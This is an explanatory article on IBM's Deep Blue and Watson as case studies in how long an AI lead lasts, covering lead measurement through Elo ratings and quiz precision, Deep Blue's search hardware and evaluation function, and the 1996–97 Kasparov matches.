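# Deep Blue and IBM Watson, and how long their leads lasted

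## What did Deep Blue and Watson win, and how can a lead be measured?

IBM built the computer systems Deep Blue and Watson to beat the best human players at a game. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2011, Watson defeated two of the most successful contestants in the history of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. Both times IBM reached a famous goal before anyone else, and enough years have passed to see who caught up, when, and what IBM gained from being first. The two cases are therefore useful for forecasting how long a leading AI team stays ahead.

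### The two matches

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996. After more work by the IBM team, Deep Blue won a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½ (a win counts one point, a draw half). According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own account, this was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time limits. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had started on chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at IBM in a very small team with C.J. Tan, Joseph Hoane and Jerry Brody. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed Deep Blue's success to a chip that searched chess positions in hardware, massive parallelism, ways of following some lines of play further than others, a database of grandmaster games, and a complex evaluation function, which scores a position without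 searching further. The team put the chess knowledge in by hand, with grandmasters as advisers.

Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million on the show. They played Watson at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in January 2011. The show broadcast the two games over three evenings a month later, and the highest combined total won the $1 million prize. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, as IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* and PBS's *Watson wins computer beats human trivia champs* (2011) report. David Ferrucci led the IBM team, which had a core of about 20 researchers. Faculty and students at Carnegie Mellon took part from the beginning, according to the university's *Watson Wins Jeopardy Challenge* (2011), and two doctoral students wrote important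 pieces of the system as interns at IBM.

"Hand-designed" describes Watson a little less accurately than it describes Deep Blue. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding candidate answers and scoring the evidence for them. Researchers chose and assembled those techniques, but they used machine learning on questions with known answers to set how much weight each score should get. Both machines were built before deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks on data) became the standard way to build AI.

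### Three things people mean by a lead

Deep Blue and Watson both won against people. In AI forecasting, a lead is instead the gap between the best system at a task and the best system that anyone else has built. Kasparov's defeat therefore does not show how large Deep Blue's lead was. Another program could in principle have been nearly as strong in May 1997 without ever playing a match against him.

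How long a lead lasted depends on what we count. The *margin* is the size of the lead at one moment, in rating points, accuracy or some other score. The *time to match* is the time between the leader's result and another team equaling it by a stated criterion. *Conversion* is the revenue, market share or success at other tasks that the leader gains from the lead.

A lead's margin, the time rivals need to match it, and its conversion into gains such as customers can easily vary independently. Suppose a chess program is 200 rating points ahead of the next best and its makers stop improving it. Rivals need four years to draw level if they gain 50 points a year, but only one if they gain 200. A team might also hold a large margin for a decade at something nobody will pay for, while a company with a thin lead that lasts a year could use that year to win customers who stay after competitors catch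 up.

A laboratory can at least test whether a system converts to other tasks, and the Watson team tried this early. In 2008 they ran DeepQA, Watson's question-answering architecture, on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition with simpler questions than *Jeopardy!*. Its accuracy at the time was above 50 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues and about 35 percent on the TREC questions. Ferrucci and colleagues then added components from two older systems designed for TREC and retrained the ranking step. Accuracy on the TREC questions rose above 60 percent, while each of the older systems on its own had stayed below 50. Selecting and fitting the added components took a few weeks. DeepQA did convert to another task, but that task was similar (short factual questions again) and the people adapting the system knew it thoroughly, so the result is weak evidence about converting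 it for use in a hospital or a call centre.

Claims that a lead was converted into gains in more distant fields are harder to judge. IBM credits Deep Blue's architecture with later uses in financial modelling and drug development. Those uses count as conversion only if the chess lead caused them, and fast parallel computers would have been developed without chess.

### Margins in chess: the Elo rating

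Chess has a good unit for margins. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives an equivalent form of the formula as part of the American federation's official procedure. If D = 200, then −D/400 is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 percent of the points. FIDE (2023) instead uses a printed table, which also gives 0.76 for any difference between 198 and 206 points. Equal ratings give 0.5, and by the formula a 400-point gap gives 0.91.

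An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. A score of 76 points from 100 games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

The formula can also convert a result into a rating difference, which shows how little a single match settles. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or 58 percent, which corresponds to a rating about 58 points above Kasparov's. If Kasparov had won just one of the two games he lost, he would have won the match 3½–2½, and the formula would put Deep Blue about 58 points below him. Under today's rules, the match would not have changed official ratings, because FIDE does not rate matches in which one player has no rating.

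AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same distinction. Winning the match did not imply that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. Going by the lists of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess engines (programs that choose chess moves), the top machine rating passed the top human rating only in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. So machines overtook the best human in 1997 if the criterion is a match, or nine years later if it is a rating list.

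Even the 2006 date depends on the assumption that the Swedish association's ratings and FIDE's are on the same scale. An Elo rating measures a player only relative to the pool whose games produced it. The Swedish association's engines and FIDE's grandmasters belong to different pools, so a 51-point gap between the two lists is only as reliable as the alignment of their scales.

Within one pool of players, the Elo formula predicts results fairly well. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between engines rated above 2900. It was largely accurate for the human games, though it ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. In mismatched games, weaker humans did slightly better than the formula predicts, while weaker engines did worse. A rating margin between two strong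 engines therefore probably understates how one-sided their games will be.

### Margins in a quiz: precision and the share attempted

A *Jeopardy!* player loses money for a wrong answer and can stay silent, so counting correct answers is not enough. The Watson team measured both precision, which is the share of attempted questions that the system answers correctly, and the share of all questions that it attempts.

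Suppose a system sees 100 clues, attempts the 60 it is most confident about, and gets 54 right. Its precision is 90 percent with 60 percent attempted. If it has to answer all 100 and gets 10 of the remaining 40 right, its precision drops to 64 percent. The system knows as much as before but now answers with less confidence. A precision figure is close to meaningless without the share attempted, since almost any system can look precise if it answers only the few easiest clues.

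How well a system estimates its confidence matters as much as how many questions it can answer correctly. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent right if they had to answer everything. One has perfect confidence estimates, so when it answers only half the questions, it picks the half that contains all its correct answers and reaches 80 percent precision. The other's confidence estimates don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its precision stays at 40 percent however few questions it attempts. The first system would far outscore the second on a quiz show, even though their accuracy over all the questions is the same.

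Prize money is a much worse measure. Watson's total was more than three times Jennings's, but players bet on some clues, and a lucky or reckless bet can swing the final score. The IBM team wrote before the match that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions, and they relied on thousands of past clues that it had not seen. Comparing those tests with human records also takes some care, because a contestant's share of clues attempted includes only those on which the contestant beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas Watson's laboratory tests had no buzzer race.

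Elo points can't be converted into precision, so Deep Blue's margin can't be called bigger or smaller than Watson's. Elo has no ceiling, and a 200-point gap means the same expected score anywhere on the scale. Precision stops at 100 percent, so equal gains are not equal achievements. Going from 50 to 55 percent removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90 to 95 percent removes half. Time to match is measured in years for both systems, so a comparison relies mostly on it.

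### When the leader stops playing

Time to match is hard to measure for Deep Blue and Watson because neither kept competing until another machine beat it. IBM retired Deep Blue within months of the rematch, as AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) recounts, and the machine went to the Smithsonian. Watson played some exhibitions against people. Two weeks after the broadcast, it lost a mock round on Capitol Hill, $8,600 to $6,200, to Rush Holt, a congressman, physicist and five-time *Jeopardy!* winner, according to PBS NewsHour's *Congressman vs. the Machine* (2011). In an article for NASA's *ASK Magazine*, Ferrucci wrote that the team had moved on to a system for medical diagnosis and treatment. No rival machine ever beat the Deep Blue of 1997 or the Watson of 2011 in a contest, because none was offered the chance.

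The date when a later system overtook the retired one has to be inferred by comparing their results against human opponents or on a common set of questions. Both measures change over time. Top players now learn from chess engines, and AI Impacts thinks the highest human rating on record is probably higher than it would have been without them. When one of the Watson researchers sorted the test clues by date, performance was worse on those from after 2002, when the show had made its clues more playful. A later system that gets the same score on newer clues as Watson got on older ones might therefore be better.

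If matching Deep Blue means beating a world champion in a match, its lead can look too long, because a strong enough program may exist for years before somebody arranges and pays for a match. But measuring against a retired machine can make a lead look too short, because the machine no longer improves. In the earlier example, a program is 200 points ahead of rivals who gain 50 points a year. If it is retired, they catch up in four years. If its makers keep working and add 30 points a year, the rivals need ten. For Deep Blue and Watson, we can measure only how long others took to reach a fixed mark. IBM could quite possibly have stayed in front for longer if it had kept trying.

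## How did Deep Blue choose its moves?

Deep Blue chose a move by working through billions of possible continuations and scoring the position at the end of each. The strongest chess programs had worked this way since the late 1970s. Deep Blue was much faster because its designers built most of the search into custom chips. By 1997 they had also fitted an unusual amount of chess knowledge onto those chips.

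### From a student project to 200 million positions a second

Hsu began the project alone in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon, as he recounts in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. He designed a move generator, a chip that produces the possible moves in a position, which was used in ChipTest in 1986 and 1987 and then in Deep Thought. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to play at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive rated games. Hsu and Campbell joined IBM in 1989, and that October Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in an exhibition match in New York.

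*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) estimated how much faster a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. The estimate relied on experiments in which Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his chess machine, Belle, play against itself at different search depths. Each extra ply (one move by one side) raised Belle's rating by about 200 points and required about six times the speed. Kasparov was rated roughly 350 points above Deep Thought, and the team added another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. Closing a gap of 550 points would take about three more plies, and therefore a machine 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so the target was about 150 million.

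This was somewhat risky, because the gains in Thompson's own experiments had tapered off beyond eight plies. The team was relying on results from later, faster machines, which had not shown the same tapering.

An interim machine, Deep Thought 2, searched 3 to 5 million positions a second with 14 processors. By 1995 it was playing about 200 rating points below Kasparov. Hsu had meanwhile spent more than three years on a new chip, compared with about six months for the old move generator. The new chip was a complete chess machine that generated moves, scored positions and controlled its own search. The first Deep Blue used this chip and lost to Kasparov in 1996. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Campbell estimated that one of that machine's searches covered 20 billion moves "or something like that", which at three minutes a move would be about 100 million a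 second. The 1997 machine used a revised chip and could sustain about 200 million a second, nearly 300 times the speed of Deep Thought nine years earlier.

The team reached its target, and the rematch was close, as the estimate implied. But chess knowledge mattered as well as speed. In 1996 the score was level after four games, and then Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu (1999) concluded that human opponents learn during a match and will exploit any serious gap in a program's chess knowledge. The team gave knowledge priority over speed in the 1997 chip.

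### Searching a tree of moves

Claude Shannon set out the basic design of chess programs in 1949, and Hsu says all modern programs follow it. A program looks at each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to a fixed depth. These moves form a branching tree, and an evaluation function scores the positions at the ends of the branches. The scores are usually measured in pawns, and positive numbers are good for the machine.

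Suppose the machine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −3 |
| B | B2 | +5 |

The program gives each of its own moves the *lowest* score among the opponent's replies, which is +1 for A and −3 for B, and plays A because its score is higher. Move B could lead to +5, the highest score of all, but the opponent would answer it with B1. The rule is called minimax, and it works at any depth. The program takes the minimum where the opponent is to move and the maximum where the program is.

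Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Once the program has found that A is worth +1 and that B1 brings B down to −3, it can skip B2. The opponent can always choose B1, so B2 cannot make B better than A. Hsu's *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) gives figures for a search of 12 plies with about 38 moves available at each turn. The full tree has about 10^19 positions, and alpha-beta needs only about 4 billion of them in the best case, when the program always tries the strongest move first. If it always tried the weakest first, it would save nothing, so much of the skill in writing a chess program goes into guessing a good order.

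A program that searches to a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange and badly misjudge the position. Suppose B1 scores −3 because the opponent's rook has just captured the machine's knight. If a pawn can take the rook on the next move, the machine gains five points and the true score is +2. Quiescence search avoids this error by following captures past the normal depth until one side has none left or prefers to stop. With B1 now worth +2, the program can no longer skip B2, and B, at +2, beats A.

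According to Hsu, an early measurement found that quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies of ordinary search. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by up to a thousand.

### One move through the 1997 machine

In game 2 of the rematch, Deep Blue surprised the grandmasters watching, who expected its queen to invade and win pawns. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and, on move 37, put its bishop on the square where Kasparov needed to put a pawn for his counterattack. The Independent called Deep Blue's play in that game a masterpiece of subtlety. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu use the search behind the bishop move to illustrate how deeply the machine searched.

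The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made of 30 workstation processors joined by a fast network. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. In a 12-ply search, one processor acted as master and searched the first four plies in software, which led to about a thousand positions. The master divided these among all 30 processors, including itself, and they searched the next four plies, also in software. This produced about a million positions, which the processors passed to the chips. The chips searched the last four plies (sometimes five) and then ran a quiescence search. The scores went back up the tree by the minimax rule, giving the master a value for each move it could play.

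Software handled the upper two thirds of the search depth but less than 1 percent of the positions. The chips handled the rest, so the software could take longer to select which lines to examine further.

The main part of each chip was a grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square, wired together in the patterns in which the pieces move. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent a signal along the lines it attacked. The circuits under attack then compared priorities to select the most valuable piece that could be taken. A second round of signals found the least valuable piece able to take it. The chip therefore generated a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, which is a reasonable approximation of the best-first order that alpha-beta needs. The grid in effect worked out all the moves to produce one, which would waste time in software but took no extra time on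 the chip because the circuits all worked at once.

A chip needed about ten clock cycles for an average position and processed 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position.

Hsu told Scientific American after the 1996 match that Deep Blue might behave differently on a second run with the same position, program and hardware, because its search was parallel. The team also found individual moves hard to explain, because they could see only one line of play from the billions of positions it searched.

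### Following forcing lines further

A 12-ply search sees six moves by each side. Grandmasters often look further when the play is forced, for example when each check in a series leaves only one sensible reply. An evaluation function is also least reliable in the middle of such a sequence. The team therefore had the software search forcing lines more deeply.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu call their method "dual credit". The program keeps a running credit for each side along each line of play. A side earns credit, often a fraction of a ply, when its move is forced, for instance because it is much better than any alternative. When the credit passes a limit, the program uses it to search deeper, in effect rounding the excess up to whole plies. With a limit of 2, a credit of 2.5 adds one ply and a credit of 3.25 adds two.

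The limit prevents extensions for isolated forced moves. Nearly every line of chess contains an obvious recapture somewhere, and if each one added a ply, the tree would grow out of control. In a long run of forced moves, each move adds credit towards the next extension, so the search can continue. In the 1997 match, forcing lines reached about 40 plies, while the search of all moves reached about 12. Since each extra ply takes six times the work, extending every line from 12 plies to 40 would have multiplied the search by more than 10^21.

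### Scoring a position

The evaluation function on each chip recognised some 8,000 features, each with a value that the software could change.

Deep Blue had thousands of features because each entry in a table of values counted as one. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu give the example of the table for rooks on files. A file is a column of the board, and a rook is usually most useful on one with no pawns in its way. A simple program might give a fixed bonus for that, but Deep Blue's chip checked several conditions together and used the combination to select an entry in the table. A simplified table might use just three yes-or-no conditions: whether the machine's own pawn blocks the file, whether an enemy pawn does, and whether an exchange could clear it. It would have eight entries, and the designers could give each its own value. A rook behind a pawn that is about to be exchanged could then be worth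 nearly as much as a rook on an open file, although a rule that only looked for pawns would treat it as blocked. Deep Blue had dozens of tables, many of them much larger than this, and together they had thousands of entries.

Some judgments combined several scores. Before the king had castled (moved to shelter beside a rook), the chip calculated how safe it would be on the king's side, on the queen's side and in the centre. It then combined the three scores based on how easy castling would be on each side and which destination looked safest. It also gave king safety less weight as pieces left the board, since an exposed king matters less once the queens are gone.

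Computing all this for every position would have been too slow, so the chip worked in two stages. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and scored the largest factors, such as which pieces each side had and roughly where they stood. If that score was so high or so low that the finer points couldn't matter, the chip stopped there. Otherwise it ran a slow evaluation, which took 11 cycles to read the board one file at a time, look up the tables and add the results. At realistic search depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow evaluation.

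Joel Benjamin, one of the grandmasters who advised on these hand-set values, joined the team full-time in 1996 and played position after position against the machine to find its mistakes. The team also tried automatic tuning, adjusting the values so that a shallow search would predict more of the moves that grandmasters had played. This was very difficult with so many values, and the team used the results mainly for guidance. Before a search began, the software could also adjust the tables to suit the position on the board and load them into all the chips.

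The team used this freedom during the rematch, according to *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington*, a set of notes by a computer-chess newsgroup member, brucemo (1997). In the lecture, four months after the rematch, Campbell said the team had made changes after losing the first game and had raised the values for king safety a little in later rounds. About half of the 8,000 features came up often, and the rest were for rare situations.

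In 1999 Hsu called Deep Blue's evaluation function probably more complicated than any in the published literature. In 2007 he wrote that it was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging a single position. Both could be true, since a list of 8,000 patterns may still be a crude substitute for a grandmaster's judgment. Even so, a crude evaluation of the position six moves later can be more useful than an expert evaluation of the current position.

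### Openings and endgames

Deep Blue often played the first moves of a game without searching. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of a few thousand positions, with a recommended move for each. As a backup, the team's software compiled an extended book from 700,000 grandmaster games. For each position, the software scored the moves by how often they had been played, how strong the players were, how recent the games were and how well they had turned out. Deep Blue added this score to its search as a bonus worth at most half a pawn, so it favoured established moves but could still choose others. If the bonus was unusually large, it played the move without searching.

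Deep Blue played the first 17 of its 45 moves in game 2 of the rematch without searching. The first nine came from the opening book and the next eight from the extended book. On moves 18 and 19 it searched, with bonuses of 0.17 and 0.09 of a pawn for the moves it chose. Kasparov then played a move that was not in the database.

The most famous move of the match, Deep Blue's knight sacrifice on move 8 of game 6, was also in the book. Deep Blue won that game in 19 moves. According to brucemo's notes, the grandmasters had put the sacrifice in the hand-made book without expecting the position to arise, and left it there because the machine scored the resulting position well. The sacrifice therefore probably shouldn't count as evidence of how well Deep Blue could search.

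For the endgame, Deep Blue had databases that gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces, and for some with six. The researchers Ken Thompson and Lewis Stiller had computed them. The databases hardly mattered in 1997, because Deep Blue used them in only one game, when the position was already a draw.

### Speed is not the same as efficiency

Deep Blue's 480 chips could each search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or in theory about a billion a second together, but the machine never came close to that. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report an average of 126 million positions a second in long searches and about 200 million in quiet positions, the figure most people quote. Hsu blamed the shortfall on communication between processors, uneven sharing of the work, and imperfect programming. He thought more software work could have made the system two to four times faster,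 but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

Positions per second measure how busy the machine was, but a parallel machine can spend time on positions it doesn't need to search. In the small tree above, a program that has finished with A can skip B2. If one chip searches A while another searches B, the second chip doesn't yet have A's value, so it may search B2 unnecessarily. *Parallel efficiency* accounts for this waste. It is the number of times faster the whole machine finishes a search than one chip would, divided by the number of chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu put it at 8 to 12 percent for the 1997 machine, which means its 480 chips finished a search roughly 40 to 60 times faster than one chip would.

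In 1995 the same team had reported efficiencies of 50 to 80 percent for a system with at most 32 chips. Extra chips evidently brought diminishing returns. IBM sold versions of the supercomputer with thousands of processors, so Hsu was right that anyone willing to pay could have built a machine with a hundred times the raw speed. On this evidence, though, it would have finished its searches much less than a hundred times faster.

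### What the team left out, and what a rival could copy

Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning, although Campbell had helped invent the technique. In null-move pruning, the program supposes that the side to move passes and the opponent moves twice in a row. If a fairly shallow search shows that the position is still good for the side that passed, the program assumes it is good and stops searching it. That assumption can be wrong, because passing is illegal in chess and in some positions a player loses only because he has to move. But Hsu wrote in 2007 that repeated null-move pruning, combined with alpha-beta, seems to cut the number of moves worth considering at each turn to about the fourth root of those available, while alpha-beta alone cuts it to the square root. With 38 moves available, that is about 2.5 instead of about 6.

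Some of the other gaps were due to time pressure. The team had evidence that the machine would play significantly better if it extended forcing lines down to the quiescence search, but thought it too risky to put the full method on the chip before the match. The chips also used a manufacturing process that was already old in 1997. Hsu thought one chip could search about 30 million positions a second with a newer process and a fresh design.

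Most of the ideas behind Deep Blue were open to anyone. Minimax, alpha-beta and quiescence search were decades old, and at a 1988 conference Hsu, Campbell and a colleague had described an early version of their method for extending forcing lines. In *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, Marsland and Björnsson (1997) reviewed such search methods, treating them as common to the field, and argued that the field had paid less attention to acquiring and using chess knowledge. A rival could also collect grandmaster games and hire grandmasters.

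The evaluation function was harder to copy, even with a full list of its features. A personal computer of 1997 ran perhaps 200 million instructions a second. At 40,000 instructions a position, it would have searched about 5,000 positions a second. By Hsu's figures, the fastest commercial program was then searching between 140,000 and 350,000. A good programmer would have found shortcuts, but a PC program could have used only a fraction of Deep Blue's knowledge without losing several plies of depth. For a few years, then, combining that much knowledge with that much depth required special hardware, and IBM had paid for years of chip design and lent the project a supercomputer. Hsu did not expect this advantage to last. In 1999 he was leaving to start a company that would make a chess chip for consumers, and he thought a desktop machine with such a chip might beat the world champion as early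 as 2000.

The hardware also made Deep Blue harder to change than its rivals. The team could change the value of a feature between games, but according to brucemo's notes they had to produce a new chip to add one. Hsu had provided a way to attach outside circuits that would recognise new features, but the team did not use it in 1997. Someone writing an ordinary program could add a feature in an afternoon and test it in hundreds of games by the end of the week, whereas the full 1997 machine only ever played six games.

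## How far ahead of its rivals was Deep Blue in 1997?

The full 1997 machine never played another program, so its margin over other programs has to be estimated from smaller or older versions. The only evidence for its margin over Kasparov is one short match.

### Forty games against PC programs

The most direct evidence comes from tests that Hsu described in 1999. While debugging the new chess chip early in 1997, the team played it against two of the top commercial programs running on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. The chip won all ten games, even though a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed had cut it to 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, so that it searched about as fast as the best commercial program could on that PC.

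The chip probably won because of its chess knowledge, which it could use without slowing down. Faster searching can't explain the result, because the chip and the programs searched at about the same speed. Hsu was about 95 percent confident from the ten wins that the chip was at least 200 points stronger than the programs. His figure is roughly right, because a player 200 points ahead scores 76 percent and, even with no draws, would win ten games in a row only about 6 percent of the time (0.76^10 ≈ 0.06).

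The team played another 30 games, using either the single chip or Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine with 24 chips. Over all 40 games the chips scored 38 points, or 95 percent. The Elo formula, solved for the rating difference, gives

D = 400 × log10(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 510

A simpler linear rule subtracts the share of points lost from the share won and multiplies the result by 400, which gives 400 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 360. Hsu put the difference at 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula.

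Even with one formula, a single game can change the figure a great deal when the score is near 100 percent. The logistic formula would have given about 440 with one point fewer and about 640 with one more. Some of the 40 games used a slowed chip and others a much faster machine, so only the first ten compare the two sides at equal speed. The developers also ran the games themselves, as part of their testing.

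Hsu's more basic objection was that the rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength" of the machine. The commercial programs had serious weaknesses in judging positions, and the chips exploited them repeatedly. A program that keeps making the same mistake can lose 20 games for one reason. Against a grandmaster who did not make that mistake, the chips would have had a smaller advantage.

### The loss to Fritz in 1995

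Two years before those tests, in May 1995, an IBM machine lost to a PC program at the eighth World Computer Chess Championship, held at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) with 24 entrants from ten countries. IBM's entry was the favourite, according to CUHK's *Computer Chess Championship Held in Hong Kong for the First Time* (1995). It played as "Deep Blue Prototype", but it was Deep Thought 2, which used the old move-generator chips and shared little hardware with the machine that beat Kasparov.

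In the fifth and last round the prototype lost to Fritz, a Dutch program running on a 90 MHz Pentium. Game-AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Fritz and another program, Star Socrates, as tied on 4 points out of 5, with Fritz winning the play-off. The prototype came third with 3½.

Hsu (1995) explained the loss a few days later in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*. Fritz reached a known position by an unusual order of moves. IBM's database of games contained that order and showed that castling there was bad, but the opening book compiled from it stopped one move too early. The machine had to calculate its own move, and it castled. It later found a move that might have saved the game, but the telephone connection to the machine dropped, and after the restart it did not have time to find the move again. It played a different one. Fritz was about six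 pawns ahead by move 16, according to a modern engine's evaluation in *The blunders in 1995 chess programs, Deep Blue vs fritz*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum.

Hsu's explanation comes from a disappointed competitor, but it includes estimates he made before the defeat. He had given the prototype about a 50 percent chance of winning the championship and nearly every other entrant about 4 percent. Before the last round he raised the prototype's chance to 90 percent, partly because it had beaten Fritz heavily in practice games. A strong favourite can easily lose one game in five rounds, and the programmers in Hong Kong were asking for seven rounds because they thought five left too much to luck.

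The loss exposed faults in both the chips and the openings. The old chips could not detect when a position was about to repeat. Hsu wrote that this had never hurt the machine before, which he took as a sign of how far the other programs had come. By 1997 the team had built a new chip that detected repetitions, and grandmasters had prepared the openings by hand. The Fritz game is therefore fair evidence that IBM's lead in 1995 was smaller than its advantage in speed suggested, but it is weak evidence of the size of the lead two years later.

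### Comparing the programs through grandmasters

Games against grandmasters offer a check on Hsu's figure of 300 to 500 points, since grandmasters did not share the weaknesses of the PC programs. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) gives the results of the Harvard Cup, an annual event in which American grandmasters played computers with 25 minutes a side. In 1995, the last year, the grandmasters won 23½–12½. The computers, mostly leading PC programs, scored 35 percent, which corresponds to a rating about 110 points below their opponents'. Most of the grandmasters were rated between 2550 and 2600, so the programs were playing at around 2450 or 2500.

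Deep Blue Jr. did much better against similar players. Hsu reported that it scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. That put its rating above 2700, among the top ten players in the world. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu record that it also beat two outside grandmasters, Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, by 1½–½ each in preparation for the 1997 match. Rohde had been one of the two best human scorers in the 1995 Harvard Cup. An earlier Deep Blue Jr., with the 1996 chips, had scored only 2½ out of 6 against three grandmasters, including a 2–0 loss to Joel Benjamin, whom IBM then hired.

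By this estimate, Deep Blue Jr. was at least 200 points ahead of the PC programs, though the comparison is rough. The PC programs had two more years to improve before the Kasparov rematch, which would narrow the gap. But they had played the grandmasters in fast games, where computers do best, and would probably have scored lower at tournament speed. The full Deep Blue also had 20 times as many chips as Deep Blue Jr., although with diminishing returns.

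Deep Blue was therefore almost certainly the strongest chess program in the world in 1997. Its margin over the best PC programs was probably between 200 and 400 rating points, which would mean scoring between 76 and 91 percent against them. The 510 points from the logistic formula look too high as a measure of general strength, because they partly reflect the repeated exploitation of a few faults. Campbell later called Deep Blue an outlier that had pushed several years ahead of PCs in speed. But its lead in strength could have been shorter, because rivals could also catch up by improving their software.

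### The two matches with Kasparov

In the first game of the 1996 match, Kasparov became the first reigning champion to lose a game to a computer at tournament speed, but he won the match comfortably. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), the general view at the time was that he would have pulled further ahead if the match had continued. Before the rematch, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six.

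In 1997 Kasparov won the first game, much as expected. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn to reach a kind of position that computers judged badly, and his pawns eventually won. He had prepared to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to make a positional mistake. He wrote afterwards that this plan worked perfectly in game 1 but did not work again.

Kasparov thought Game 2 decided the match. He played passively, and Deep Blue slowly squeezed him until he resigned after its 45th move. Chess players on the internet found that he could have forced a draw by *perpetual check*, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His team told him at lunch the next day, and he agreed after thinking for five minutes. Schaeffer and Plaat call the final position drawn, while Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "possibly drawn".

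Kasparov could not understand how a machine that found the quiet bishop move on move 37 could miss an easy draw eight moves later, and he suggested that people had helped it. Schaeffer and Plaat, who had both worked on game-playing programs, did not find the contrast strange. Deep Blue's first choice on move 37 was to invade with its queen, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the pawns he lost. It switched to the bishop, after spending about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three. Deep Blue could search deep enough to see this, but not quite deep enough to see the draw by perpetual check, which Kasparov also missed.

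The next three games were draws, but Kasparov had chances to win each one. He had a dominating position in game 3, missed at least one win in game 4, and had an advantage in game 5 that several grandmasters expected to be enough to win. Deep Blue saved game 5 with a series of moves that let it give perpetual check.

That left the score level before game 6, which Deep Blue won with the knight sacrifice from its opening book. Kasparov had allowed the sacrifice on move 7 by pushing a pawn to attack the knight, a known mistake in that opening. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Years later Kasparov gave a different explanation, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes. He said he knew about the sacrifice but expected the machine to retreat the knight, because computers did not give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain. He had not considered that the move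 might already be in the book.

On either explanation, game 6 is poor evidence of Deep Blue's strength. After the sacrifice, the machine still had to play the attack well, but Kasparov was already in serious trouble.

### What six games can show

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains that a *performance rating* is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. Adding the 58 points implied by the match score to Kasparov's rating of about 2815 gives Deep Blue a performance rating of 2873. Hsu rounded this to 2875 and added that six games were too few to take the number seriously.

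Six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. Suppose two players are equal and draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in 1997. Each wins a quarter of the games and loses a quarter, so a game is like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head. Winning a six-game match takes at least 3½ points, or 7 heads in 12 tosses, which happens about 39 percent of the time. So Deep Blue would have had a good chance of winning the match even if it had been no better than Kasparov.

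The same model works for unequal players if the coin is biased to give the expected score. A machine 100 rating points weaker than Kasparov would score 3½ or more in about one match in ten, and one 200 points weaker would do so in about one in a hundred. A machine 200 points stronger than him would score 3½ or less in about one match in seven. The result is therefore compatible with a machine somewhat weaker than Kasparov or a good deal stronger, but it largely rules out one that was much weaker.

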